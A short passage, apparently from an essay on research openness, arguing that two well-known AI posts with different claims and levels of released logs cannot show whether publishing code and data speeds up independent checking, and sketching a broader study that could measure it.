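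These two posts don't show that releasing everything leads to quick checking. They differed in subject, length and type of claim as well as in what their authors released, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in checking came from the logs. Both were also famous. Willison tried the game prompts because so many people were discussing the post, and a student who publishes equally complete logs may wait months for anyone to open them.

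The cases also don't show which kind of claim is more often true. Cammarata's estimates may hold up when the companion paper appears, and further sessions may show that Astra's repair of Qwen was a lucky run. To measure the effect of releasing code and data, somebody would need to follow many posts with similar claims and audiences, ideally including those that nobody read, and record who tried to check each one and what they found.
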